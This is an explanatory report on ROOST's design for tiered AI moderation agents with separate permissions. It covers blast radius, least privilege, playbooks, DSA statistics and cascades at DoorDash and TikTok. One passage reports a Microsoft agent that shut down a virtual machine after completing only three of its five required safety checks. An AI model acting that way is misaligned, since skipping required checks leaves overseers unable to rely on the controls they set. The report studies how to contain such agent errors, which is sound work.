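# Tiered AI agents in content moderation: adding review capacity while containing mistakes

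## How platforms review content, and what an error costs

Content moderation means finding posts, messages and accounts that break the law or a platform's rules, and deciding what to do about them. Platforms have trust-and-safety teams for this, made up of reviewers, analysts and engineers who use a good deal of software. Until recently, that software was mostly hand-written rules and statistical filters. Some teams now also use AI agents, which are language models that can look things up and take several steps on their own. These teams give different agents different permissions: one gathers evidence, another helps a human reviewer, and a third is allowed to take one narrow kind of action against content or accounts.

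In April 2026, ROOST, a non-profit that builds open-source safety tools, published *How to Deploy AI Agents for Safety*, a template for tiered moderation agents by Shen, Raghunandan and colleagues. It argues that such agents can extend a team's reach "without expanding the blast radius of any mistakes". Whether they can depends on how much harm a mistake does, which varies widely with the kind of decision and how soon somebody notices the mistake.

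### The path of one reported comment

ROOST divides moderation into four stages: detection, investigation, review and enforcement. Suppose a comment under a popular video advertises a trading site and promises quick returns, and a user reports it.

Detection is how the comment comes to the team's notice. Here a user flagged it by pressing a button, but software does most detection. Hash matching compares a compact fingerprint of an image or video with a bank of fingerprints of known illegal material. A classifier scores each new item for how likely it is to break a rule. A rules engine checks every event on the platform against conditions that analysts have written. In *Stop Reinventing in Isolation*, a talk about ROOST's tools, Blaede and Bertucio report that one such engine at the social network Bluesky handles over 45 million events a day. The first set of automated rules there produced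 more than 100,000 enforcement actions daily.

During an investigation, an analyst checks the account that posted the comment and might find that it is two days old and failed verification, and that the comment closely resembles posts from a known group of spam accounts. The analyst wants to know whether one person is advertising or a ring of accounts is working together, because removing a single comment would not stop a ring.

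A human moderator checks the comment against the platform's written policy. The comment might be fraud, unwelcome but harmless advertising, or a real customer's clumsy praise. Moderators, many of whom work for outsourcing firms, go through queues of such cases and pass the hard ones to specialists or lawyers.

In enforcement, the platform acts on the decision. Once a person has decided, software usually hides the comment, suspends the account for a week or bans it. The platform may then have legal duties. US law requires platforms to report child sexual abuse material to a national clearing house. The Digital Services Act (DSA), the European Union's main law on online platforms, requires the platform to send the commenter a statement of reasons. *Record Sufficiency* (2026) lists what the statement must contain: the restriction and its scope, the facts, the legal or contractual ground, how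 to seek redress, and whether automated means played a part.

Many decisions skip the middle two stages. When a match is close enough or a score is high enough, software goes straight from detection to enforcement, and a person looks at the case only if the user appeals.

### How much there is to decide

Platforms must also file a copy of each statement of reasons with the EU. In early September 2026, the European Commission's *DSA Transparency Database* showed 3,804,771,378 statements from 367 active platforms for the previous 180 days, or about 21 million a day. Platforms reported 43% of the decisions as fully automated, so people had at least some part in about 12 million a day. The true workload is larger because the database covers only the EU and leaves out content that moderators reviewed but took no action on.

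The Commission's official share of decisions made without human involvement is 43%, but PwC's *Trust and Safety Outlook 2026* (2026) gives higher figures for automation. It cites an analysis of the same database, without naming who did it, for the claim that 97% of detections are automated and that platforms make more than half of their removal decisions fully automatically. These figures can all be right because they measure different things. *When Transparency Falls Short* (2026) explains that platforms report automated detection and automated decisions in separate fields, so a comment that a classifier flags and a moderator removes counts as automated only in the detection field. PwC's second figure covers only removals, while the Commission's 43% covers every type of restriction, of which disabling access to content is the most common.

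The total behind that share is rather odd, though. Maynard, in *From Aggregate Reports to Individual Decisions*, found that a single service, Google Shopping, files the large majority of all statements, nearly all of them about product listings. He also points out that the data are self-reported and unaudited. The Commission has not settled how reliable they are. In December 2026 it reported on a workshop with the largest platforms that discussed data quality and inconsistencies between the database and the platforms' own transparency reports.

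Figures for social media alone give a better idea of the pressure on reviewers. In *Trading nuance for scale?*, Papaevangelou and Votta (2025) analysed 439 million moderation decisions that eight large social platforms reported between September 2023 and January 2024, and found that the platforms enforced the vast majority automatically. Facebook reported almost 96 million of them. Its transparency report for the preceding months listed 1,362 human moderators. If people had made all of Facebook's decisions, each moderator would have faced more than 570 a day, including weekends.

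Decisions take longer when people make them. In the same data, TikTok's median delay for decisions specific to France, where manual handling was common, exceeded 30 days, and YouTube's median sometimes exceeded 100 days. This is a correlation, and platforms may well send people the cases that would be slow anyway. The data are also not fully reliable, since X reported that it moderated everything by hand and on the same day, which contradicts its own transparency reports.

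More staff would shorten the queues but cost more money. Shen and colleagues note that the work is also changing, because generative AI lets spammers make every message different, which defeats tools that look for copies. They add that fear of false positives, meaning action against people who did nothing wrong, keeps teams from automating more.

### Precision, recall and two kinds of error

Precision and recall measure how well a filter or a reviewer performs. Precision is the share of enforcement actions that were correct, and recall is the share of real violations that were found.

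Suppose 200 of 10,000 comments are fraudulent. A cautious filter removes 100 comments, 90 of them fraudulent, so its precision is 90% (90 of 100) and its recall is 45% (90 of 200). Ten people lose a legitimate comment, and 110 fraudulent comments remain in view. The team then lowers the score at which the filter acts, and the filter removes 300 comments, 180 of them fraudulent. Recall doubles to 90%, but precision drops to 60%, and 120 people lose a legitimate comment.

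With the same filter, a team can usually improve one measure only by making the other worse. A better filter, or better evidence about each case, can improve both.

Accuracy alone doesn't show any of this. A filter that removed nothing would still be 98% accurate, because it would be right about 9,800 of the 10,000 comments. This matters for official reporting because the DSA requires platforms to publish the accuracy and error rate of their automated systems, as the Commission explains in *How the Digital Services Act enhances transparency online*. TikTok, for instance, reported that later checks confirmed 97.6% of its automated decisions, according to the trade publication Global Dating Insights. If the checks covered enforcement actions, that figure is the system's precision, and about 24 in every thousand actions were wrong. It doesn't show how many violations the system missed. Recall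 is harder to measure because somebody has to search through the content that nobody acted on, where violations are rare.

Low precision produces wrongful enforcement, which harms the person whose comment is removed, while low recall leaves up harmful content, such as a fraudulent comment that persuades a reader to send money. Shen and colleagues describe a romance scammer who spends four months winning a target's trust before asking for tens of thousands of dollars. A team that counts only its wrongful actions would record no error if it missed this scam.

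Platforms make both errors often enough to matter. The European Commission reported in February 2026 that users had challenged 165 million decisions through platforms' internal appeals since the DSA took effect, and that platforms had reversed 30% of them. *Plattformen schludern bei Hassrede und Accountsperren*, an article by the German outlet netzpolitik.org, summarises results from the Appeals Centre Europe, an independent body in Dublin that hears disputes about moderation. The Centre found that the content should have been removed in 63% of the cases it examined where a platform had left it up, and that 52% of the removals it examined were wrong. Neither set of figures is an error rate for moderation as a whole, because people appeal when they think they have a case.

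Some wrongful actions also do much more damage than others. If a platform wrongly hides a comment, its author loses one remark. A wrongful ban can take away years of posts, contacts, private messages and, for someone who sells through the account, an income. It may also cut the person off from the place where they would normally complain. A precision of 95% might therefore be tolerable for hiding spam comments but unacceptable for banning accounts. Missed harm varies too, from an irritating advertisement to the loss of someone's savings, so a team cannot sensibly use one threshold for every decision.

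### What makes a language model an agent

A classifier takes in a comment and returns a score, such as 0.94 for fraud, and a separate rule determines what happens to comments that score above 0.9. The classifier considers the author's profile, or whether 50 other accounts posted the same link, only if an engineer has included that information in its input.

An agent is a language model that can use tools and data over several steps. It receives a task and instructions, chooses a first step, such as fetching an account's history, and uses the result to choose the next, continuing until it reaches an answer or a stopping point. Shen and colleagues define an agent by its job, its tools and its playbook, a set of written instructions for doing the job. Agents still use classifier scores, but as one kind of evidence alongside account age, device records and similar posts.

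A classifier can score the trading-site comment at the detection stage. An agent could do much of the investigation and, with the right tool, could also remove the comment.

An agent can also go wrong in more ways than a classifier, whose error is a bad score on one item. An agent may fetch the wrong account, misread what it finds, or skip a step, and then base its next actions on that mistake. *A Safety and Security Framework*, a 2025 paper with a case study of a research assistant from the chip maker NVIDIA, lists tool misuse and "cascading action chains" among the risks particular to agents.

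Microsoft describes a case from outside moderation, in which an agent had permission to shut down virtual machines (computers simulated in software) after completing five safety checks. During one run, a logging service failed after the third check. The agent matched the situation to a stored memory of an earlier safe shutdown and shut the machine down anyway. Microsoft described this as "Right authority, wrong action." A precision figure for the agent's final decisions would count such a case as an error only if the outcome was bad, and would not show that two checks were missing.

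### What "blast radius" means

The term "blast radius" comes from explosives, where it is the distance within which a blast does damage. Engineers who run large computer systems use it for the part of a system a single failure can affect. If they send a faulty update to every server at once, the blast radius is the whole service. If they send it to one server in a hundred first, most users never notice, and the engineers can withdraw the update before it spreads. In computer security, the blast radius of a stolen password is everything the password opens, so engineers try to give each person and program only the access the job needs.

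Shen and colleagues borrow the phrase without defining it. In moderation, it covers at least four things, and a safeguard that reduces one may leave the others unchanged.

The harm from a mistake depends partly on how much a single action can affect. Hiding a comment affects its author and the readers of one thread, while a ban affects everything an account does. Adding an image to a hash bank can affect everyone who later posts that image, so one wrong entry may lead to thousands of removals without any further decision.

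Software also repeats the same mistake in every similar case, whereas a moderator who misunderstands a policy gets it wrong in one queue, and a colleague may well read it correctly. At Bluesky's reported rate of 100,000 automated actions a day, an error rate of only 1% would mean 1,000 wrongful actions daily. These would probably fall on the same sort of user each time, such as people who write in a dialect the system handles badly.

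The longer a mistake goes unnoticed, the more often it is repeated. Users do not reliably report mistakes. Some never learn that a platform has made their posts less visible, and others leave without complaining. Harmful content that moderation misses can go unnoticed even longer, because the victim of a slow scam does not yet know there is anything to report.

Finally, the cost of an error depends on whether the platform can undo the action. It can restore a hidden comment in a moment, but the conversation will have moved on. If it reopens a banned account, the owner may still have lost weeks of trade. Reversal also depends on a working appeals process. In October 2025 the European Commission provisionally found that Facebook and Instagram users could not explain why they were appealing or attach evidence. Meta has since promised a text box and room for three files, commitments that the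 Commission made binding in November 2026, according to The Brussels Times' *EU forces Meta to streamline challenges to Facebook and Instagram moderation*.

Outside appeals have been no more reliable for reversing bans. Bans are the most common complaint to the Appeals Centre Europe, but Meta supplied the material needed for a review in fewer than 100 of more than 4,600 admissible complaints about closed Facebook and Instagram accounts. The Centre sided with the user in about a third of the cases it could examine. When a platform provides nothing, the user wins by default, but the Centre's decisions do not bind the platform, so the account can stay closed.

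## Three agents with separate permissions

Shen and colleagues say that teams commonly fail by giving one agent wide access to data, a full set of tools and the freedom to decide how to use them. They write that such an agent will "hallucinate, make mistakes and produce results that no one can justify". They propose dividing the work among three agents, so that the agent that searches most widely cannot enforce anything and the one that can enforce has only one way to do so.

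The five authors work for ROOST, Block (a payments company), Discord (a chat platform) and Notion (which makes software for notes and shared documents). They know the work first-hand, but they also have a stake in the design, since ROOST builds tools that such agents would run on, and Block and Notion already use agents of this kind. ROOST's profile on the blogging site Longform lists the post under the longer title *From Promise to Production: How to Deploy AI Agents for Safety*, dated 30 April 2026. ROOST changed its own plans for agents later that year.

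### What each agent may do

The three agents differ in what they may read, what they may change and when they have to stop. The table follows Shen and colleagues' descriptions.

| | Investigation agent | Assistant agent | Production agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Job | Find out what lies behind a report or an alert | Help a reviewer with an open case | Take one type of enforcement decision |
| May read | All the platform's entities and their relationships | The case in front of the reviewer | Not specified |
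| May write | Case files, and records that link related accounts | Summaries and suggestions | Its one type of decision |
| Output | A case, with a recommendation | A summary of the evidence, suggested rules, notes on gaps in policy | An enforcement action or an escalation |
| Must stop | When the case reaches the review queue | When the reviewer gives a verdict | When a case is ambiguous |
| Who checks it | The reviewer who receives the case | The reviewer, who makes the decision | People who sample and monitor its actions |

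An investigation agent has to read widely because it can't know at the start which accounts or posts will matter. If it wrongly concludes that 40 accounts belong to one spammer, the result is a misleading case file, and the accounts stay open until somebody acts on it. The agent can also write some records. In the paper's example, it creates a case and, if it finds accounts working together, a new record linking them. Agents check for these links when they read about an account, so a later investigation could treat a mistaken link as established.

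An assistant agent works only while a moderator has a case open, and its job ends when the moderator gives a verdict. In the case about the comment advertising a trading site, the agent could summarize the account's history in a paragraph, point to the relevant passage of the policy and note that the policy doesn't mention paid testimonials. Because it has no enforcement tools, it can harm a user only by influencing the moderator's decision.

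A production agent can act on a user's content without waiting for a person. Its permission covers one type of decision, such as hiding comments that link to known fraudulent sites, so a team that also wanted automatic suspensions would need a second production agent with its own playbook.

Shen and colleagues do not say which types of decision are suitable. Limiting an agent to one type does not by itself keep the harm small, because that type could be banning accounts, and a wrongful ban harms the user far more than a wrongly hidden comment. They also do not say what the production agent may read. An agent that sees only the text of a comment will hide some comments it would have left alone had it seen the commenter's history.

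### Least privilege

The separation follows the security principle of least privilege, which gives each program only the access its job needs. A program that prints invoices, for example, needs to read customers' addresses but not to change prices. If the program has a fault, or an attacker takes control of it, its permissions limit the damage. This works even when engineers didn't foresee the fault, which makes the principle attractive for language models, whose mistakes are hard to predict. *Securing AI Agents*, a guide from Auth0, a company that sells login software, recommends least privilege for AI agents.

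Shen and colleagues cite OWASP, a non-profit that publishes lists of common security risks in software. Its list for applications built with language models includes "excessive agency", which means that an agent has permissions broad enough to take harmful actions nobody intended or authorised. OWASP (2025) added a separate top ten for agents, which highlighted the misuse of tools and the abuse of identities and privileges. The US standards body NIST was still working on standards for agents when Shen and colleagues wrote, and they expected it to arrive at a similar view.

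TechRepublic's *OWASP Drops First AI Agent Risk List* describes a principle in OWASP's list that goes further than least privilege. Under "least agency", an agent gets only as much autonomy as a safe, bounded task requires. This limits how much the agent decides for itself, as well as which tools and data it can reach. An investigation agent has a good deal of agency because it chooses how to search the data, but it has no privilege to enforce. A production agent has that privilege and should have very little agency, since its playbook specifies in advance when it may act.

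Each agent needs its own account and permissions, because separate roles protect people only if the software enforces them. According to TechRepublic, many agents inherit the credentials of a person or a whole system, which makes it hard to tell who did what and gives attackers a way to gain more permissions. If a team ran all three moderation agents under one administrator account, the investigation agent could ban users even if its role didn't include banning.

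Read access is also a privilege that can cause harm. An investigation agent can see device records and connections between accounts, and perhaps private messages on some platforms, so a leak from it could hurt people even though it never enforces anything. Shen and colleagues say much more about limiting what agents may do than what an investigation agent may see.

Least privilege also doesn't prevent an agent from making mistakes within its permissions. The Microsoft agent that shut down a virtual machine after three of its five safety checks was authorized to shut machines down. To prevent such errors, a team has to govern how the agent uses its permissions.

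### Entity schema, harm taxonomy and playbook

Shen and colleagues require three things besides permissions: an entity schema that describes what exists on the platform, a harm taxonomy that defines what counts as harmful, and a playbook that sets out how an agent should do its job. They describe the schema and taxonomy as directions, and the playbook as a constraint. The invented extracts below show what each might contain for comment spam.

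An entity schema describes the things on a platform and how they relate. Platforms organise their data differently and often spread it across several tools, so without a schema the agent has to guess what exists and how to find it.

```
actor    an account
         writes content; may belong to clusters
         signals: account_age, reputation, device_fingerprints
content  a comment
         has one author; sits in one space
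         signals: similarity_hash, classifier_scores
space    the comment section under one video
         contains many comments
cluster  accounts or comments that appear to be connected
         signals: coordination_score, confidence
case     a file for the reviewer
         points to comments, accounts and clusters as evidence
```

With this description, an agent that starts from one comment can find its author, the clusters the author belongs to and the other comments under the same video. The signals are facts and scores that the platform attaches to each entity. Shen and colleagues want platforms to add these signals to each event record as it arrives, so that the agent immediately sees, for example, that a comment has a similarity of 0.94 to a known bad cluster and that users have flagged the channel 12 times.

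A harm taxonomy is the platform's list of harms, with the severity of each and the responses the platform permits. People and agents use the same list, so a reviewer who opens a case that an agent labelled "comment spam" knows what the label means.

```
harm: comment_spam          severity: low
violative:
    the link is on the list of known fraudulent sites
    response: hide the comment
needs review:
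    several accounts post similar promotional text,
    but the link is not on the list
    response: send to the spam reviewers
needs classification:
    accounts seem to act together, but no listed harm fits
    response: send to the policy team
```

The three outcomes in this extract come from Shen and colleagues. "Violative" means the content or behaviour clearly matches a harm on the list, and an agent with the right permission may then act on it. "Needs review" means the case may match a listed harm but somebody has to judge it. For example, a group of suspicious comments would go to a queue for experts. "Needs classification" is for cases where the signals look bad but the taxonomy has no suitable entry, such as a network of accounts that like and follow the same small businesses for no obvious reason. The people handling that queue try to understand the behaviour and may add it to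 the taxonomy.

Separating the last two outcomes is useful because they call for different work. A spam reviewer can decide whether a borderline comment breaks an existing rule, but can't properly decide whether the platform should have a new one. ROOST observed in its May 2026 roadmap that platforms have well-understood policies for single pieces of content but seldom define them for patterns, such as sequences of behaviour or groups of linked accounts. An agent that had to fit every case into an existing category would probably mislabel the new kinds of abuse that an investigation is supposed to find.

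A team would also need a way to record that a comment breaks no rule, because many user reports concern such comments and none of the three outcomes covers them. Without it, an agent would have to treat these comments as at least worth reviewing, and the queue would fill up with cases that should be closed.

The last extract is a playbook for a production agent that hides spam comments.

```
job:    hide comments that link to known fraudulent sites
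input:  comments that users or classifiers have flagged as spam
tools:  read_comment, read_author_signals, hide_comment, escalate
steps:
  1. Read the comment and its author's signals.
  2. If any signal is missing, escalate.
  3. If the account is more than a year old, escalate.
  4. If the link is on the list and the spam score is at least
     0.98, hide the comment.
  5. Escalate everything else.
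record: the evidence used and the result of each step
```

The threshold of 0.98 is invented like the rest, and Shen and colleagues don't suggest one. They ask that a playbook treat gaps in the evidence separately from doubts about the model's reasoning, and that the agent hold back if either is a concern. Steps 2 and 4 apply this advice simply. Step 3 exists because a long-standing account that suddenly posts a fraudulent link may belong to someone whose password was stolen, and a person can help the owner as well as hide the comment.

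The playbook limits an agent in two ways. The list of tools is a hard limit, because an agent with no tool for banning accounts cannot ban anybody, however badly it reasons. The numbered steps are text that a language model normally follows, but it might skip one. A team can turn some of the steps into hard limits by writing them into the tools. For example, the `hide_comment` tool could check the account's age and the spam score itself, and run only if both were within the permitted range.

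However, all three agents use the same schema and taxonomy, so an error in either would affect all of them despite their separate permissions.

### The argument that mistakes stay contained

Shen and colleagues make their claim about the blast radius in one sentence and do not set out a formal argument for it. The reasons are spread through their post, and amount to six premises and a conclusion:

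1. **Separate powers.** The investigation and assistant agents have no enforcement tools, so their mistakes affect a user only if someone else acts on them.
2. **Narrow write access.** The production agent can take only one type of decision, so the worst it can do to a user in a single step is to take that decision wrongly.
3. **High thresholds.** It acts only when confidence is high, so a large share of its actions should be correct.
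4. **Escalation of doubt.** It passes ambiguous cases on, so a person decides the cases that it would be most likely to get wrong.
5. **Auditable steps.** Each agent leaves a record of the evidence it used, so a reviewer can work out how a mistake happened.
6. **Continuous sampling.** People keep checking some of the production agent's actions, so they should notice a recurring mistake before it has affected many users.
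7. **Conclusion.** A team can therefore handle more cases without any mistake doing more harm than before.

The premises about separate powers and narrow write access are the most secure, because ordinary software can enforce them and they hold even when the model is wrong. High thresholds and escalation are weaker, because an agent that is confident in a wrong conclusion will act on it instead of escalating. Records and samples don't protect the first user affected by a mistake, but they can reduce how many more users it affects.

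Shen and colleagues say that the design makes an agent's decisions reproducible, which is a stronger claim than that a reviewer can reconstruct them. A record can show which account the agent looked up and what it found, but the agent might still reach a different conclusion from the same evidence a second time, because language models can give different answers to the same question.

None of the premises concerns putting things right for the user. A disagreement between a human auditor and the production agent is meant to lead to a recalibration, which should improve the agent's future decisions, but the proposal does not include restoring comments the agent has already hidden or telling the people who wrote them. This may not matter much if the agent's single decision is easy to undo, but it matters a great deal if the decision is a ban.

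The conclusion also depends on what counts as one mistake. Suppose a team's moderators hide 500 comments a day and are right 96% of the time, so they wrongly hide 20. The team adds a production agent that hides another 2,000 a day and is right 98% of the time, so it wrongly hides 40. The team's overall precision rises from 96% to 97.6%, but the number of people who wrongly lose a comment triples, from 20 to 60 a day. If the agent's 40 errors are unrelated, each is no worse than a moderator's error, and the claim holds. If all 40 come from one misreading of the policy, they are better described as a single mistake that affects 40 people every day until somebody corrects it, a larger blast radius than a typical moderator's mistake would have.

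Shen and colleagues also don't say what they are comparing the design with. Three restricted agents are plainly safer than a single agent that can read everything and take any action. Compared with the filters that already remove content automatically on most large platforms, a production agent that sees more context might do less harm or might make new kinds of mistakes. The hardest comparison is with a team that has no automatic enforcement, because there the production agent would introduce wrongful actions that no person decided to take. Shen and colleagues publish no error rates for any of the three agents, so readers can't settle any of these comparisons from their post.

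### What exists in software

ROOST's two main tools predate the agent design. Osprey, the rules engine that Bluesky uses, also lets analysts search the events it has checked. Coop is a review console where moderators work through queues of cases and carry out enforcement. Shen's *Introducing ROOST's Roadmap & Inaugural Technical Design Committee* (December 2025) listed both tools' priorities for 2026, including simpler ways to write rules, a shadow mode for testing rules before they take effect, and quality checks on reviewers' work. Agents were not among the priorities, although Shen asked readers where they thought AI could help.

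The roadmap of May 2026, published soon after the post on agents, named two things ROOST would have to build before it could add AI features. The first was a data abstraction layer. Osprey and Coop receive only the events that a platform streams to them, while account histories and reputation scores often sit in other systems. The layer would let a platform declare its entities and their relationships, attach further context to content and query all of it together. The second was a safety decision taxonomy, with the three outcomes described above and what ROOST called a "self-extending feedback loop" for new kinds of abuse. A team would be wise to keep a person in that loop, because a badly drawn category would cause errors in every agent that used it.

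The next roadmap, for the second half of 2026, is more cautious. It sorts most work into "Now", "Next" and "Later", and puts the agent work under "Later".

| Part of the design | Roadmap of May 2026 | Roadmap for the second half of 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Data abstraction layer | Integration with Coop in 2026, early exploration in Osprey | Initial version under "Later" |
| Safety decision taxonomy | Integration with Coop in 2027, "Next" for Osprey | No mention |
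| Agents | Agent-assisted review in Coop, with a person in the loop, in 2027 | Specifications for an investigation-agent module under "Later" |
| Shadow mode for rules | Osprey, in 2026 | No mention |
| Sampling of automated actions | No mention | Coop, under "Next" |

Even in the "Later" entry, ROOST promises only specifications that would let an agent carry out a playbook in some future release. The entry covers only the investigation agent. To explain its general direction, ROOST said it would strengthen its core infrastructure and the work of human reviewers "rather than relying on speculative capabilities". It did not say whether it meant agents, or why it had moved them. Staffing may have played a part, since in May ROOST had not yet hired any full-time engineers for its development team.

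Despite the change, help from a language model with writing rules and investigating abuse remains under "Now" for Osprey. Shen reports in *Osprey 1.1.0* that the release can connect to a language model from OpenAI, Anthropic or the platform's own servers, as a first step towards letting analysts question Osprey in plain language. Nothing changes for platforms that don't connect a model. Shen also announced an experimental feature for drafting rules inside Osprey. A draft has no effect until it is merged into the live rules and the engine reloads. She presents the feature as a convenience for analysts, but a team could put the same barrier between an investigation agent and the live system.

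Other features support parts of the containment argument. Osprey 1.1.0 writes an audit entry each time it evaluates a rule, which helps people reconstruct an incident. ROOST's June 2026 release announcement, *Coop 1.0*, describes settings that let an administrator grant each role individual permissions and require moderators to choose a policy reason before they act. ROOST built these controls for human staff, so a team would have to check whether they work equally well for an agent with its own account.

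Osprey and Coop still operated independently when ROOST released Coop 1.0. ROOST was working on a way for reviewers in Coop to see what Osprey had flagged and send their decisions back. The agent design relies on that kind of exchange, because reviewers have to see the results of an investigation and their corrections have to reach the rules.

ROOST has also offered templates through the ROOST Model Community, its programme for sharing open safety models. According to Shen and colleagues, the programme's public code repository contains an example entity schema, a file of signals, a harm taxonomy and a playbook. It also has versions adapted to YouTube and Discord, which use the same general vocabulary but leave out data that those platforms do not share with outside developers. Shen and colleagues call the templates starting points and ask other teams to contribute playbooks, since investigating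 fake accounts on a social network takes different steps from investigating stolen cards on a payment service. The headlines on ROOST's blog up to *Coop for Kyodo*, in November 2026, announce new safety models and software releases but no collection of playbooks and no agent modules. A team that wants all three agents therefore has to build them itself, as Notion has done.

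## How the three agents work together and where the extra capacity comes from

Shen and colleagues illustrate their design with a suspicious promotional comment, much like the one about the trading site. Their example stops at the review queue, so readers have to infer the later steps from the general descriptions of the agents.

| Step | Who acts | Where the step comes from |
|---|---|---|
| Flag the comment | A reviewer | Worked example |
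| Search from the comment to its author, similar comments and any cluster | Investigation agent | Worked example |
| Open a case and send it to the review queue | Investigation agent | Worked example |
| Summarise the evidence | Assistant agent | General description, applied here by inference |
| Decide | A reviewer | General description, applied here by inference |
| Turn the verdict into instructions for later cases | Not specified | Inferred |
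| Hide clear repeats and escalate the rest | Production agent | General description, applied here by inference |

### From one comment to a suspected ring

The investigation agent has to work out whether the comment comes from a lone spammer or a coordinated ring. It can check the author's account for its reputation, any clusters it already belongs to, and its device fingerprints (browser and hardware details that help identify a device). It can also compare the similarity hashes (short codes that are alike for similar texts) of the other comments under the same post, list the accounts behind the matching comments, and look up each account's reputation and devices.

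Suppose the video has 600 comments, and 38 of them, from 31 accounts, closely match. Of these accounts, 26 are less than a week old and use the same three devices. The other five are years old and share no devices with the rest. The agent creates a cluster record, opens a case that points to the comments and accounts as evidence, and sends the case to the review queue with a recommendation.

Neither similar wording nor shared devices would be enough evidence alone, because viewers often repeat a joke or a slogan in almost the same words, and everyone at a school may use the same few computers. It is much harder to find an innocent explanation for new accounts that share devices and post the same advertisement.

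The search in the example would also fail if the ring posted one comment under each of 38 videos, because the agent would find no similar comments beside the first. To catch the ring, it would have to notice that the author already belonged to a cluster, or follow the device fingerprint to other accounts, which the example doesn't include.

Shen and colleagues write that "at no point does the agent guess", which fairly describes the search, because the entity schema tells the agent where to look. The agent still has to judge whether the five older accounts belong to the ring, and it could get that wrong.

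### From the verdict to the next spam comment

While a reviewer has the case open, the assistant agent could point out that five of the 31 accounts don't fit the pattern. The reviewer might then hide all 38 comments, ban the 26 new accounts and ask the owners of the five older ones to reset their passwords, in case somebody has stolen them.

According to ROOST's documentation for the review console Coop, deleting a comment or banning an account starts with a request from Coop to the platform's own server. The platform's code then carries out the action.

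The next morning the ring returns with new accounts and the same trading site. The production agent can hide the new comments only if somebody has put the reviewer's verdict into a form it can use, for instance by adding the site to the list of known fraudulent sites. Shen and colleagues don't describe this handover, but they do say that an investigation agent can write a detection rule for the rules engine Osprey, where the team can test it before use. A team could handle the list the same way, with the agent proposing an entry and a person approving it. Letting the production agent learn directly from each verdict would save that step, but one reviewer's mistake would go straight into automatic enforcement.

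If spammers repeat the same address, an ordinary rule in Osprey is enough to hide the comment, and it is faster and cheaper than using a language model. A production agent is more useful when the spammers vary their approach, perhaps by misspelling the address, or by moving it to their profile and writing "see my page" in the comment. An agent that can read the profile could still recognise the site.

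The agent has to escalate any case it isn't sure about, but Shen and colleagues don't say where those cases go. A comment with a listed link from a nine-year-old account could go to a reviewer. Several dozen comments promoting an unknown site would be better suited to another investigation, which would send them back to the start of the chain.

Only the production agent makes decisions that people would otherwise have to make. The other two agents can shorten the work on each case, and the investigation agent can also combine many reports into one case.

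### Cascades that sort by difficulty

Moderation teams used cascades before they had agents with separate roles. In these older cascades, every stage answers the same question, such as whether a message is abusive, but each stage costs more to run than the last and should answer it better. A cheap filter clears the easy items, a larger model checks what is left, and people may take the hardest cases. In ROOST's cascade, the agents do different jobs, and a case reaches the reviewer because somebody has to decide it, even if the investigation was easy.

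Sorting by difficulty saves money because most content is harmless. If a small model costs *c* per item, a large one costs *C*, and the small model sends a share *p* of items to the large one, the average cost per item is *c* + *pC*. With invented prices of 1 and 100 and a share of 2%, the average is 3, compared with 100 for sending everything to the large model.

Later stages cannot catch a violation that the first stage has cleared, because they never receive it. If the first stage catches 90% of violations and the second catches 90% of those it receives, the whole system catches 81%, and improving the second stage cannot raise that total above 90%.

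The delivery company DoorDash uses a cascade of this kind to check chat messages between customers and drivers before sending them. Pereira (2025) explains in *SafeChat* that the company began with three layers. A free moderation service cleared about 90% of messages, and a fast language model cleared most of the rest, which left 0.2% for a slower and more precise model. That model scored each message from 0 to 5 for profanity, threats and sexual content. After several months, DoorDash had about 10 million data points, which it used to train its own small model to replace the first two layers.

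Pereira reported that the small model alone then handled 99.8% of messages, mostly in under 300 milliseconds, while flagged messages could take up to three seconds. Pereira's later talk, also called *SafeChat* and published in August 2026, says only that "less than 10%" of DoorDash's more than 4 million daily chat messages reach the language model. On that volume, 0.2% would be 8,000 messages a day and 10% would be 400,000. The two statements don't strictly conflict, but they leave the running cost very uncertain. The share may have changed, since DoorDash has trained nine versions of the small model and can adjust the score at which it passes a message on.

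The scores let DoorDash match its response to the severity of the message. Software censors swear words but delivers the rest of the message. It blocks insults and threats, and after a threat it also offers the recipient a free cancellation. In the most severe cases, the software cancels the order. Pereira's 2025 article adds that severe or repeated offences go to human safety staff, who may suspend or permanently remove the user. People therefore decide on the sanctions with the most lasting effects, although somebody can still lose a meal or a fare when the software cancels an order.

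DoorDash reports that incidents fell by about half. The 2025 article applies this figure to low- and medium-severity incidents, and the talk applies it to incidents driven by verbal abuse. Both compare incidents before and after launch, so other changes at the company could account for part of the fall. Neither source gives the share of blocked messages that were harmless.

The talk also illustrates the weakness of cascades. Some users wrote their abuse in abbreviations, and the small model cleared the messages as safe, so the language model, which might have understood them, never received them. DoorDash learned of such gaps when cases reached its safety staff, and it retrained the small model on more examples.

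*Filter-And-Refine* (Wang, Shi and colleagues, 2025) describes TikTok's two-stage cascade for video, where large models are especially expensive. The first stage is a router that compares each new video with a bank of known high-risk ones and passes on only the videos that resemble something in the bank. The second stage is a language model that can also process images, built on a fairly small model with 7 billion parameters. It answers yes or no to a question about the video, and the system turns how strongly the model favors "yes" over "no" into a score between 0 and 1. The team can then set a threshold on that score, as it would with an ordinary classifier.

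The router removed 97.5% of the traffic, and Wang and colleagues put the computing cost at 1.5% of the cost of running the large model on everything. These figures are hard to reconcile. If every video costs about the same, running the model on 2.5% of them should cost at least 2.5% as much, and the paper doesn't explain the difference. Either way, the saving is very large, but 2.5% of 100 million uploads would still be 2.5 million videos, far too many for people to watch.

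In live tests on 12 types of violation, automatic enforcement actions rose by an average of 41.27%, with increases for individual types between 22% and 66%. Precision improved by 19.16%, but Wang and colleagues don't give the starting level or say whether they mean percentage points, so it is unclear whether the number of wrongful actions rose or fell. For example, with 41% more actions overall, wrongful actions would fall if precision rose from 75% to 90%, but increase if it rose from 50% to 60%.

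The large model did much better than TikTok's older type of classifier in offline tests. Its F1 score, which combines precision and recall, was 61.29 out of 100 against 36.81, the paper's headline improvement of 66.5%. Most of the improvement came from training on TikTok's own material, since the model without that training scored only 31.32, below the older classifier. But the 50,000 test videos all came from the router's output, so the test couldn't reveal violations that the router had missed. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that the router may miss some.

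*Scaling Up LLM Reviews for Google Ads Content Moderation* (Qiao, Dogra and colleagues, 2024) describes a similar, earlier system that Google built for image advertisements. The system started with 400 million images from 30 days and looked for those that might break a policy on sexual content. It selected images that resembled known violations or came from accounts with a record of violations, removed duplicates, and chose a varied sample to represent the rest. A language model reviewed about 400,000 images, or one in a thousand. The system then copied each label to near-identical images, which can also spread mistakes.

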